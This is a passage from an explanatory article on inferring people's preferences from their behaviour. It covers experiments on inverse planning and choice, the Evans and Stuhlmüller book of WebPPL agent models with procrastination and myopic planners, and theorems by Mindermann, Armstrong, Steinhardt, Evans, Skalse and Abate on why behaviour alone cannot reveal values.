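Psychologists have tested other parts of the model on many more stimuli. In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), people watched an agent move through a maze with three possible goals, A, B and C. The animation paused along the way, and viewers rated how likely each goal was. The mazes differed in where the goals were and whether an obstacle had a gap. When the agent walked around an obstacle with a gap, viewers thought B was a less likely goal, because the gap would have been a shortcut to B. They were comparing what the agent did with what it would have done if it had another goal, as inverse planning requires.

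The researchers compared people's ratings from 99 stimuli with the predictions of several models, all of which used softmax choice. A model in which the agent has one fixed goal correlated with the ratings at 0.82, where 1 is a perfect linear match. A model in which the goal occasionally changes reached 0.97. In the fixed-goal model, detours counted as noise, and the best-fitting noise parameter was 0.5, compared with 2 for the changing-goal model (lower values mean more random choices). Adding a systematic reason for the detours made the agent look less erratic, and Evans and his coauthors included naïveté to get the same effect.

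The changing-goal model also suggests that Alice may have set out for the café and changed her mind. When agents in the mazes turned toward a new goal, viewers quickly switched their judgments to it. Sixteen other people saw the whole path before judging what the agent's goal had been at an earlier point, and their answers also fitted the changing-goal model best. The 2016 model keeps utilities fixed, so it doesn't include a change of mind as an explanation. The closest explanation its subjects could rate was a wish for variety.

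High correlations can also hide differences between models. A simple rule based only on the agent's latest movements had a correlation of 0.96, almost as high as the best model's. But it failed when the latest steps were ambiguous and the earlier path was not. When an agent had gone around the obstacle instead of through the gap, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule made them about equally likely. Baker and colleagues had to examine those cases separately to show that people were using the whole path.

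The strongest experimental evidence concerns false beliefs. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed people a student looking for lunch at food trucks. In one scenario, the student walks past a Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees a Lebanese truck and returns to the Korean one. Viewers concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck, which is not in the scene. Understanding the disappointed noodle-seeker requires the same kind of inference.

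Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in each scenario. The researchers compared their average ratings with a full model of beliefs, desires and perception, with two versions that each lacked one component, and with a rule based on cues from the student's movements:

| Model | Correlation with ratings of desires | Correlation with ratings of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
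| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues, with 10 fitted weights | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Leaving out false beliefs made the model worse at predicting judgments of desire as well as belief. An onlooker who ignores what the student thought was around the corner will also misread what he wanted to eat. The cue-based rule nearly matched the full model on beliefs but did worst on desires, and its weights had to be fitted to the ratings. In another experiment, viewers could not see the food carts and had to infer their locations from how someone searched for them. The full model's correlation with those judgments was 0.91, and the cue-based rule's was 0.61 even with a new set of weights.

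These results support the half of the 2016 model that deals with ignorance but provide little evidence about temptation. Baker and colleagues generated 78 scenarios for the main experiment and left five out of the analysis because a rational agent would not have behaved as the agent in them did. The results from the remaining 73 show that people understand agents who are mistaken but rational. The three small experiments of 2016 are still the main evidence from walks like these on how people interpret someone who abandons a plan without learning anything new.

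### How people treat single choices

People often see only what someone chose and what the options were, not the path the person took. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, gave 85 students a set of 47 cards. Each card showed a choice someone had made between bags of candy or, for about half the students, sets of electric shocks. The students ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked, or could tolerate, one particular item, X.

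Someone who takes candy X alone over a bag of four other candies probably likes X a lot, but taking X along with three other candies over a bag with just one reveals little, because almost anyone would do the same. A softmax model of choice, used in reverse to infer preferences from choices, captured these differences without any parameters fitted to people's answers. Its ordering of the choices had a rank correlation with people's average ordering of 0.98 for candy and 0.90 for shocks.

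One reduced model used only part of Bayes' rule and did poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.51 for candy. It calculated how probable the choice would be for someone who liked X best, but not how probable the same choice would be for people with other tastes. The students evidently considered both, and the 2016 model must do the same when it compares temptation with false belief as explanations.

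The method worked less well for shocks. Of the 39 students whose shock rankings the researchers analyzed, 21 were better described by a rule using only one feature of the choices, such as the number of shocks accepted. The feature that fit best varied from student to student. Some people may therefore use shortcuts when every option is unpleasant, even though the average ordering looks Bayesian. Only averages and proportions were reported for the 2016 experiments, so it is unclear whether their subjects differed in this way.

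Another experiment by Jern and colleagues tested whether people expect others to choose perfectly. Thirty online participants compared pairs of choices that would be equally informative if everyone were a perfect maximizer, always picking the best option. For instance, seeing a perfect maximizer choose X over A several times reveals no more about their preferences than seeing it once. Participants nevertheless took the repeated choice as stronger evidence of liking X, and their judgments departed from the perfect-maximizer prediction in all eight comparisons.

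Onlookers therefore allow for some randomness. The researchers interpret it as hidden factors, such as calories or a wish for variety, and doubt that people would expect the same randomness in a choice between $10 and $20. But an onlooker can allow for randomness without suspecting a systematic error like Fred's.

### Are onlookers right?

All these experiments measure how well a model agrees with onlookers, who may be wrong. If people share a mistaken theory of why others smoke or overeat, an algorithm that reproduces their judgments will reproduce the mistake. The 2016 experiments could not detect this, because nobody could ask the walker on the grid what she wanted. Evans and his coauthors acknowledged the problem in their conclusion and named two priorities for further work: more realistic settings and alternatives to human inferences as the standard for evaluating algorithms.

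People project their own tastes onto others, which is a known source of error. Jern and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Orhun and Urminsky, who found that people's own attitudes toward political candidates influenced their judgments of what others thought of them, even when the others had voted differently. Someone who loves donuts may likewise think Alice's stop was sensible, while a vegetarian may think it showed weakness. Averaging many judgments does not remove this error if most of the judges share the same taste.

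Onlookers' judgments about bias are easier to test when they can be compared with real behavior. The economist Anastassia Fedyk ran such a test on procrastination, described in *Asymmetric Naïveté* (2016). In it, 57 accounting students predicted when they or their classmates would choose a company for a project and email the choice to the instructor. Their predictions about themselves averaged 22 days before the deadline, and their predictions about classmates averaged 9 days. The actual average was 7 days.

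Fedyk also measured present bias in an experiment where people chose how much tedious work to do, either immediately or at a later date. The published version, *Asymmetric Naïveté* (Fedyk, 2025), reports the results using β from quasi-hyperbolic discounting, where 1 means no present bias. Participants' actual β was 0.82, but they believed that other people's was 0.87 and their own was 1.03. They therefore anticipated about 70 percent of other people's bias and none of their own.

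This is the best available reply to the objection that onlookers are a poor standard, because people do expect others to abandon plans and are roughly right about how much. But in the 2016 version, which also reports the result in rounds of work, participants chose 3.3 fewer rounds when the work was immediate, and expected others to cut back by only 1.4. Fedyk's participants were also predicting the average behavior of a group doing a task they knew, whereas an algorithm has to judge one person from a few actions. And correctly predicting that someone will put off work doesn't show whether they would be better off doing it sooner.

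Other evidence suggests that people forget about bias when they interpret individual choices. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* that people expect others to act rationally, and that large language models appear to share this expectation, which does not match how people actually behave. A language model could therefore agree closely with people about what someone's choices reveal and still be wrong about that person. In a test like those in the 2016 paper, that agreement would count as success.

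## Runnable demonstrations: the online book on agent models

A simulated agent's values are known exactly, because whoever writes the program sets its utilities, whereas judgments about real people are hard to check. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2016) presents a series of simulated agents as short programs that readers can run and change. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) announced the book as a way to teach readers to build richer models of human planning that include biases and limits. The Future of Life Institute funded the work, with an additional grant from the investor Alexander Tamas.

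Readers can edit and run each block of code on the book's website without installing anything. For example, they can change a utility or a discount constant and watch the agent take a different route. Many of the exercises work this way. In one, the reader has to find every change to the utilities that would make a diner go to Donut South.

The programs are written in WebPPL, which Goodman and Stuhlmüller built by adding random choices and several inference methods to a small part of JavaScript, as they explain in *The Design and Implementation of Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2014). According to WebPPL's *Introduction*, the language has no `for` loops and generally does not let a program change a variable's value. Programmers instead use functions, including functions that call themselves, which suits an agent that plans by simulating its own later choices.

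The early chapters cover optimal agents, starting with a single choice and moving on to walks through a town, then to problems where the agent cannot see the whole state or has to learn how its surroundings work. The fourth chapter covers how an observer can infer an agent's utilities and beliefs from its actions. The fifth introduces biases and limits, including time inconsistency and short-sighted planning, and shows how to infer biases and preferences jointly. The book ends with a chapter on several agents reasoning about each other and a guide to its code library.

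Most chapters change one feature of an agent or its world at a time. In one chapter, for example, a hiker takes a short path above a steep hill to reach a peak. When the program adds a 10 percent chance of slipping sideways at each step, she takes the long way around. Softmax noise in her choices has little effect on her route, because a fall would lower her utility so much. An observer who did not know the path was slippery would have trouble explaining the detour.

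### Choosing by inference

Evans and colleagues mostly use planning as inference, whereas most planners compare the options and pick the best one. The agent imagines taking an action at random, supposes that it got the result it wanted, and works out which action it probably took. For example, if Tom wants pizza and only the Italian restaurant serves it, then supposing that he ate pizza means he must have gone to the Italian restaurant.

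This works when every action's result is certain, but can fail when results are uncertain. In the earlier example, Tom has a 20 percent chance of a spectacular meal at the Italian restaurant and a 5 percent chance at the French one. If he supposes that his meal was spectacular, the probability that he chose Italian is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.05), or 80 percent. But the French restaurant has the higher expected utility, because its meals are less often bad.

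The book therefore replaces the strict condition with a score, which WebPPL's `factor` command adds to a run of the program. One of the book's examples draws 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability and adds the square of the draw as a score. Scores are logarithms of weights, so the relative weights are 1, e and e^4, and the program returns 2 about 94 percent of the time. The 2016 planner produces softmax choice the same way.

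The same method can represent two people trying to coordinate. Alice and Bob want to meet but have lost their phones, and each is 55 percent likely to go to the more popular of two bars. If Alice assumes they will end up at the same bar, her probability of going to the popular one rises to 60 percent. If she also takes into account that Bob is reasoning about her in the same way, and the program repeats this mutual reasoning to a depth of ten, the probability reaches 98 percent.

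The main benefit for preference inference is that the agent and the observer can use the same command, `Infer`. The agent uses it to make choices based on its utilities, and the observer's program wraps a second `Infer` around the agent to work out probable utilities from those choices. A researcher who can write down how a biased person chooses therefore does not have to derive a new method for learning that person's preferences, although the program may still take a very long time to run.

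### Putting off a task

The book's procrastination problem gives an agent ten days to finish a task. Doing the work lowers the agent's utility by 1, and each day of waiting takes 0.1 off the reward. The reward arrives a day after the agent finishes, so the ninth day is the last useful chance to work.

Suppose the reward starts at 4. An agent that does not discount gets 4 − 1 = 3.0 by working on the first day and 2.9 by working on the second, so it works at once. A Naive agent with k = 2 compares the same two plans as follows:

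Work today: −1 + 4/3 = 0.33

Work tomorrow: −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45

Waiting a day reduces the present weight of the work by two-thirds, a gain of 0.67. It also makes the reward later and slightly smaller, but that is a loss of only 0.55. So the agent waits, fully expecting to work the next day.

On the second day the comparison comes out the same way, and it continues to do so through the eighth day, when working is worth 0.10 and waiting 0.31. On the ninth day, waiting means giving up the reward, while working is worth −1 + 3.2/3, or 0.07. The agent finally does the task, for a total gain of 2.2 before discounting instead of the 3.0 it could have had. (A Sophisticated agent with the same values would wait only one day, because it foresees that if it also let the second day pass, it would not start until the fifth.)

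In the chapter on joint inference, Evans and colleagues reverse the problem. An observer sees the agent wait eight times and then work, and has to infer how much the agent values the reward. They compare a model that includes only agents that do not discount with one that also includes Naive agents with k of 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. Both models allow eight possible values for the reward, from 0.5 to 8, and five levels of softmax noise.

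Without noise, the 40 combinations of reward and discount constant lead to only three kinds of behavior:

| k | Rewards for which the agent works on day 1 | Rewards for which it works on day 9 | Rewards for which it never works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | none | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | none | 0.5 |
| 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | none | 0.5, 2 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4 | 0.5, 2, 3 |
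| 4 | none | 6, 7, 8 | 0.5, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The bottom row includes agents that never carry out their plans. With k = 4 and a reward of 5, the agent intends every day to work the next day, but at its last chance the value of working is −0.16, so the agent lets the deadline pass.

After the observer has seen eight waits, the model that assumes no discounting can use only the top row, where the only agent that waits has a reward of 0.5, too small to make the work worthwhile. The model therefore assigns a probability close to 1 to the agent not caring enough about the task to do it. It assigns last-minute work a probability of 0.005, which comes from the small chance that the agent is choosing nearly at random.

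The model that allows discounting can use the whole table. Sixteen combinations fit the eight waits, and in four of them the agent works on the ninth day. That would give a probability of 0.25, but including noisier agents lowers it to the book's figure of about 0.2. Under this model, the agent is still more likely to miss the deadline, because it may care too little about the reward or discount too steeply to do the work even on the ninth day.

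When the agent does the work, almost all of the first model's estimates change. A careful agent would not have worked for a reward of 0.5, or waited if the reward were larger. Under the new estimates, the agent is extremely noisy and the reward is well above the cost. An agent that tossed a coin every morning would have only a 1 in 256 chance of waiting eight times in a row, but no other explanation available in the model fits better.

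The second model's estimate of the noise hardly changes. Its probability shifts to the four combinations that also predict the last-minute work. Their average reward is 6.25, compared with about 3 for all sixteen. If the agent then got another task of the same kind, the first model would predict a start within a few days, as if the agent were tossing a coin, while the second would predict another last-minute finish.

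### How far the procrastination example reaches

The 0.2 depends on which agents the observer considers. Without agents that have k = 4, only eight combinations are consistent with the observed waiting, and only one of them leads to last-minute work, so the noise-free probability falls from 0.25 to 0.125. Readers can check this by deleting one number from the program. The direction of the result is more robust than its size, because any noise-free agent that does not discount and values the task above its cost would have started on the first day.

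The inference also depends on when the reward arrives. In the book it comes a day after the work, so someone who discounts exponentially has no reason to put off a worthwhile task. But a student's grade usually comes on a fixed date. Suppose the agent discounts exponentially by 20 percent a day and the reward always arrives on day 10. Waiting one day then reduces the present disutility of the work by 0.2, while the lost 0.1 of reward, nine days away, is worth only about 0.01. This agent leaves the work until the ninth day, as it planned from the start. An observer who assumed that the reward came a day after the work would mistake this consistent student for a biased one.

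Research on real students supports this concern. *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task* (Chebolu and Dayan, 2024) describes three mechanisms for students' delays, and as its title indicates, not all of them involve a mistake. The book's comparison covers only agents that don't discount and Naive hyperbolic discounters. If a student waits for another reason, the second model will probably attribute the delay to hyperbolic discounting because it includes no other systematic cause of delay.

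The table also has no agent that starts on the fourth or sixth day, though plenty of people do. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* similarly criticizes a related model, in which people give extra weight to present costs, for predicting that people either follow the most efficient plan or procrastinate indefinitely. The paper proposes that the strength of the bias varies randomly from one step to the next. If k varied this way in the book's problem, an agent with a reward of 4 and a usual k of 2 would start on the first day that k fell to 0.5. With a fixed k, the observer must treat every such start as noise.

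### Planning with a short horizon

Some people pass up good opportunities because limited computation, rather than temptation, keeps them from looking far enough ahead. The book models this with two kinds of myopic agent.

A reward-myopic agent acts as if time will run out after a fixed number of steps, C_g. With C_g = 5 and 1,000 steps to go, it chooses the first action that is best over the first five steps. It then plans again for the next five. This resembles a Naive hyperbolic discounter, which also favors early rewards, keeps replanning and is wrong about its future self, but the myopic agent needs far less computation. It does badly when a reward comes only after a long unpleasant stretch, as in climbing a mountain. One remedy is to give the agent artificial rewards along the way that stand in for the value of reaching the top.

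An update-myopic agent counts every future reward but assumes that observations after C_m steps will not change its beliefs. It actually keeps learning after that point, so its model of its future self is also wrong.

The book illustrates this second limit with a traveler looking for dinner in a foreign city. Restaurant A has a known quality of 3. Two restaurants farther away have qualities of 5 and 0, but the traveler can tell which is which only by looking inside. An optimal agent walks over, looks, and eats at the better one. An agent whose C_m is shorter than the walk assumes it will have to choose blindly when it gets there, for an average quality of 2.5. It therefore settles for restaurant A or checks somewhere closer.

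Both shortcuts can work well on simpler problems. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. Evans and colleagues run a reward-myopic agent, which looks just one step ahead, on a two-option problem with 100 choices. Its average reward comes close to what it would earn by knowing the better option from the start. The agent needs noise in its choices or its surroundings to do this, because otherwise it would never try an option that looked worse. The book also cites laboratory experiments in which people made systematic errors on small problems that computers solve easily, and in which an update-myopic model fitted people's choices on simple bandits well.

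### Chocolate or champagne

Short planning horizons also make preferences harder to infer. In the book's example, an agent can choose an option that always gives chocolate or one whose result is unknown but always the same, so a single try reveals it. The agent thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the result is champagne, which it values at 20, and a 70 percent chance that it is nothing. The observer knows all this, sees the agent choose chocolate first, and wants to infer how much the agent likes chocolate.

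Let c be the utility of chocolate and N the number of choices. An agent that sticks to chocolate gets Nc. If it tries the other option first, it has a 30 percent chance of champagne every time, which adds 6N on average. Otherwise it gets nothing once and then chocolate for the remaining N − 1 choices. For c below 20, an optimal agent therefore refuses to explore only if

Nc > 6N + 0.7(N − 1)c

which simplifies to c > 6N/(0.3N + 0.7). With two choices, c must be above 9.2. With nine, it must be above 15.9, because finding champagne would pay off for longer. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares c with the 6 it expects from a single try, however many choices remain.

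An observer who assumes optimal planning must conclude that people who stay with chocolate for a long time like it a lot. The book's observer starts with 21 equally likely values for chocolate (the whole numbers from 0 to 19, and 25), which average about 10. Under the optimal model, the estimate rises to 15.5 if the agent gets to choose twice and to 19 if it gets to choose nine times.

The second model also allows for reward-myopic agents and gives a 40 percent prior probability to looking only one step ahead. Its estimate for chocolate is 14.6 with two choices and 15.0 with nine. Over the same range, its average estimate of C_g falls from about 2.9 steps to 2.3. It puts the longer refusal down to short-sightedness more than to a love of chocolate. (A note in the book's source marks this program for repair, but these figures follow from the definitions if the agent chooses without noise.)

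Watching the same agent over different lengths of time would help separate the two explanations. If c is 12, an optimal agent stays with chocolate when it has two or three choices to make but explores when it has four or more, while a one-step planner with the same taste never explores. The book's program gives each model one first choice at one horizon, so it cannot use this difference.

The program fixes the agent's beliefs, which rules out another possible explanation, pessimism. If the agent thought champagne had only a 10 percent chance, then with nine choices it would stay with chocolate whenever c was above 10, rather than only when c was above 15.9.

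Impatience can have the same effect. In an earlier chapter, someone chooses a skiing destination each year for ten years. Tahoe is known to be worth 1, Switzerland is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 1.5, and Chile has a 10 percent chance of being worth 5 and is otherwise worth nothing. Someone who does not discount the future tries both unknown places, but someone who halves the value of each later year tries Switzerland and never Chile, because the possible gain from Chile is too far in the future. An observer who didn't know how impatient this person was might conclude that they expected little from Chile.

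### The cost of exact answers

WebPPL can compute these probabilities exactly by following every possible run of the program and adding up the weights. For the agent on a line, storing and reusing answers (memoization) kept the number of calculations manageable.

It works less well when part of the world is hidden. The agent must then plan from each belief it could come to hold, and two routes to the same place may leave it with different beliefs. Suppose someone will eat out ten times without knowing each restaurant's chance of serving a good meal. If the order of the visits does not matter, there are 286 possible records of good and bad meals with two restaurants, 92,378 with five, and about 20 million with ten. An optimal planner must compute what to do after each one. This growth is why Evans and colleagues call even simple bandits intractable.

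Biases also increase the amount of computation. In the procrastination problem, the program has nine decisions to analyze for an agent without discounting, one for each day on which the agent might still be waiting. A Naive agent may judge the ninth day differently depending on whether it is eight days away, seven days away and so on, so the program must store a separate answer for each delay, which makes 45 decisions in all.

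The observer then has to repeat the planning for every candidate agent. The model without discounting has 40 candidates, one for each combination of 8 rewards and 5 noise levels, and adding 5 discount constants raises the total to 200.

Myopic agents need less computation to plan. One of the book's programs times an optimal agent and an update-myopic one on bandits with two to eight choices, and the myopic agent's running time grows more slowly. The chapter on reinforcement learning has an agent that updates its beliefs but does not plan ahead at all, and it handles 500 choices between options that give a reward 50 and 60 percent of the time. Faster planning helps an observer only if the person being observed uses a similar shortcut. Otherwise the faster planner can lead to wrong conclusions about what the person wants.

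### Unfinished chapters and later users

Evans and his coauthors planned to say more about computation, one of the main obstacles to using the models outside small examples. The book's source contains a page titled *Dynamic programming*, on exact enumeration and caching, and another on techniques for inverse reinforcement learning. Both have been stubs since March 2016. Each has a title and a one-line description, and the second also has a reminder that an appendix could discuss an earlier method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng.

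Notes in the source of the reinforcement learning chapter describe another gap. People often do not know how their surroundings work and must learn this while they act, so an observer would need to model how they learn. Precise predictions are difficult because there are many possible learning methods, and most involve randomness or arbitrary settings. The film viewer who has not yet discovered thrillers presents the same problem.

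According to the book's technical notes, the WebPPL language is also no longer actively maintained, so Evans and colleagues keep a 2019 version on the site to make sure the examples still run. A reader can therefore still reproduce the procrastination result, but a researcher starting a large project would probably choose another language.

The book is still used as teaching material. *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, a resource page from the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT, recommends it alongside the textbook of the same name by Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2016), which also uses WebPPL. StampyAI, a volunteer project, includes several chapters of the agent-models book in a public collection of writing on AI alignment.

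Others have built similar tools. A WebPPL library on the software registry npm simulates agents with adjustable rationality, discounting and look-ahead, and infers these traits from behavior. Its agents can also care about trust and guilt, their own or someone else's. The library's documentation does not credit the book, so the resemblance may reflect a common approach.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) cites the book for the idea that a programmer can specify an inverse problem by writing the forward one and placing inference around it. The paper also warns that existing software does not scale to rational models of sophisticated AI agents. To solve this, it proposes a new programming language in which large neural networks can be components of a probabilistic program.

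Memo, a more recent language for modeling how people reason about other minds, addresses part of the problem of speed. It runs on graphics processors, which can do many calculations at once. Its basic commands include "knows," "wants" and "chooses," and several laboratories use it. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) describes memo and cites the book.

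Chandra and colleagues also argue that most models of this kind mix knowledge about minds with knowledge about a particular task, such as the fact that people cannot walk through walls. The book's code partly avoids this because its library takes a description of a world and a list of traits and returns an agent. The same planning code can therefore be used for an agent walking past a donut shop or one putting off an assignment. But someone still has to specify the world, the possible utilities and the possible biases for each new problem before the observer can infer anything.

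## Theorems: what behavior alone cannot reveal

An observer without a list of possible biases cannot learn how people plan from their behavior alone, however much data there is. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They did the work at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Evans was building his models of biased agents.

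### Any reward fits some planner

A planner, in their terms, is whatever turns a reward function into behavior. It takes a reward function R, which plays the same role as the utility function U, and returns a policy π, which specifies an action for every state. A person is then a pair (p, R), and the observer sees only the result:

p(R) = π

Mindermann and Armstrong set aside the problem of limited data by assuming that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy and how the world works. Such an observer can predict every action and would learn nothing more by watching.

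Even this observer cannot rule out any reward function. Let p be a planner that returns π no matter what reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, and p is allowed because nothing yet limits what a planner can be.

Alice's walk into Donut North shows what this means. The 2016 model explains it by temptation. Mindermann and Armstrong describe three other kinds of pair that fit any behavior whatsoever:

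| Reading | What Alice values | How she plans | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted | The café, by 10 to 0 | Misjudges what she will do at the corner | Getting past Donut North |
| Fully rational | Exactly the steps she took | Always takes the best action | Repeating the same walk |
| No preferences | Nothing | Takes this walk whatever she values | Nothing |
| Anti-rational | Any steps except the ones she took | Always takes the worst action | Any other walk |

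In the fully rational reading, the reward is 1 for the action Alice takes in each state and 0 for every other action. In the anti-rational reading, these rewards have the opposite sign and Alice picks the action with the lowest reward. All four readings predict the same steps and differ only in what they imply about how to help her, so watching her on more evenings or in other towns cannot show which is correct.

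An assistant who cannot narrow down the reward function risks serious mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who showed that for any policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. Suppose the assistant has to choose between donuts and the café for Alice, who could value each anywhere from −1 to 1, so the largest possible loss is 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller one.

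### Why simplicity does not help

Many curves pass through the same set of points, and scientists usually choose a simple one. An observer could likewise prefer the simplest pair that fits. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the pair.

For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, and this takes little extra code. So no fitting pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A program for the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three odd readings. For the reading without preferences, those lines add a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that always returns the policy. Each odd reading is therefore at most a small constant, c, longer than the shortest pair that fits.

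Simplicity also can't distinguish the correct pair from its exact opposite. If α and all the utilities in the softmax rule change sign, their products stay the same, and so do the choices. This holds for the Naive and Sophisticated planners too, because their forecasts of later choices follow the same rule. With Alice's utilities reversed, the donuts still total 0 but the café totals −10, so an assistant that accepted those numbers would send her for donuts.

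The argument has a gap, which Mindermann and Armstrong partly acknowledge. The constant c depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single character. Even a small difference in length can matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit, so ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less probable. Mindermann and Armstrong also need the correct pair to be much longer than the policy to conclude that the odd readings beat the correct one. They argue for this at length but call it a conjecture.

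Their reasons are that a correct pair must state how strong each bias is, and that human judgments of what counts as a mistake depend on much more than the behavior. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for a product, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Americans and Indians explain the same behavior differently, and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Choosing one pair therefore adds information that the policy does not contain.

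On the other hand, the shortest program for Alice's policy may well run a Naive planner on her utilities. The fully rational reading would then contain the correct description and merely relabel its output as what she wants. Someone who examined the program could find both the planner and the utilities, but would still have to decide which to call her values.

### What the Oxford model assumes

The 2016 model avoids these readings because its observer considers only a few planners, all of which favor actions with higher discounted utility, since α is always positive. If the observer also considered negative values of α, with priors that treated positive and negative values alike, every utility function would remain as probable as its opposite after any number of walks. Ruling out negative α therefore lets the observer distinguish a utility function from its opposite, which no observation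 of Alice could do.

Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative because they specify which behavior counts as roughly rational. They compare the result to David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. They also think people must share assumptions of this kind, since people constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes and often agree.

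The case for a positive α is strong, because hardly anyone would say that a person prefers something they always avoid when they can. Human agreement supports the rest of the model less strongly, since people who watched one walker's three dinners split almost evenly over which food the walker preferred. Preference reversals in the laboratory also cannot settle whether discounting is a bias or part of what people want.

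Asking Alice would help, but her answer is also behavior. An anti-rational planner could make her say "the café" for the same reason it makes her walk. Her answer is evidence of her preferences only if we assume that people usually try to report them truthfully. This assumption is modest and does not depend on hyperbolic discounting, so her answer could provide a separate check on conclusions drawn from her walks.

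### Good predictions with the wrong values

Even after an observer rules out the absurd planners, the remaining candidates may not include the way a person actually plans. Jacob Steinhardt and Evans examined this problem in a 2017 essay on misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model of the agent and how the agent really chooses. Training an algorithm to predict actions does little to make it infer the right hidden values if the wrong ones predict almost as well.

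In one of their examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99 of the 100 days. A model with the correct goal could be right every day, but if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal and mispredicts two days, it scores worse than the false model. The false model's mistake about what the person wants shows up only when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the false model predicts that the person will ignore it and keep doing the boring work.

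Steinhardt and Evans take seriously the objection that real behavior is more detailed than this. The way someone studies, for instance, shows that they are working toward an exam. But they give a counterexample from the history of language modeling. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built around trees. Knowing the underlying structure may matter too rarely to improve the average prediction score.

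Misunderstanding which actions are open to someone causes similar errors. If an observer wrongly thinks a person could have done something, the person will seem to have avoided it on purpose. It is also hard to say what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. If software labels the blow as a choice, the inference algorithm will treat it as evidence of the pilot's values, and it cannot correct this because it never observes the pilot's mental processes.

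The observer may also be wrong about what people know, as with the disappointed noodle-seeker. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. The 2016 model can represent such a mistake only if the programmer has included the relevant belief. It cannot represent someone who repeatedly forgets a password, and an algorithm that ignores forgetting might conclude that this person likes resetting it.

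Inferring long-term plans requires long records of the same person, which are rare. Most data consist of short records of many people, and totals may not show what individuals did. If a candidate's support rises by 2 percentage points after a speech, 2 percent of voters may have switched to the candidate, or 6 percent may have switched to the candidate and 4 percent away. Internet companies follow individuals for years, but only online. They may see a student reading course notes every day but not the exam or internship the student is preparing for.

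More data would reduce some of these problems, but not the one Steinhardt and Evans illustrate with a smoker named Bob. Bob would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone, perhaps because he is in denial about his health or convinced he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior correctly in a wide range of situations, including ones that never occur. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard methods would not find his true values even with data from an endless series of random hypothetical situations. People reject the theory because of what they know about addiction, and that knowledge is hard to state as a formal assumption.

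### How much misspecification is too much?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors standard methods can tolerate. It considers an observer who has unlimited data on someone's policy but assumes the wrong model of how that person chooses. The error is tolerable if the inferred reward function always has the same best policies as the true one. A stricter test requires the two reward functions to rank all policies in the same order.

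A model that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error. The softmax model passes the first test exactly when, in each state, the person has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the one that is actually best. The mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. Under the stricter test, the softmax model tolerates only a wrong value of α.

Fred violates the condition because he prefers to abstain but usually smokes. Alice also violates it on the corner beside Donut North. The theorem therefore generalizes the argument about Fred's smoking. Modeling human error as noise is safe as long as people choose the best action more often than any other, but otherwise it can give the wrong answer.

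Skalse and Abate also found that none of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount rate or a wrong transition rule, which describes how actions change the world. They presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct results, but later proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that this is not guaranteed.

The proof uses a scale from 0 to 1 for the distance between two reward functions, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. If the assumed exponential discount rate is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward function can be as far as 0.5 from the true one, which means the two are nearly unrelated. The same holds for an error in the assumed transition rule. The discounting result applies to any environment in which some action affects what happens next.

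Large rewards and losses that cancel each other out cause this. Suppose walking onto a corner gives 950 units of utility, and walking off it a step later takes away 1,000. For someone who discounts by 5 percent per step, the loss has a present value of 0.95 × 1,000 = 950, so the two cancel and don't affect behavior. At a discount of 6 percent, the present value of the loss is only 940, so passing the corner seems to bring 10 units, as much as Alice's entire preference for the café. With larger rewards and losses, an even smaller difference in the discount rate would have the same effect.

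Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for small errors in the observed behavior. Part of it is less alarming than it sounds, because their scale ignores the overall size of the rewards. Under the softmax model, picking the café 501 times in 1,000 implies a preference for it, and picking it 499 times implies the opposite preference. This is a complete reversal on their scale, even though the person hardly cares which option they get.

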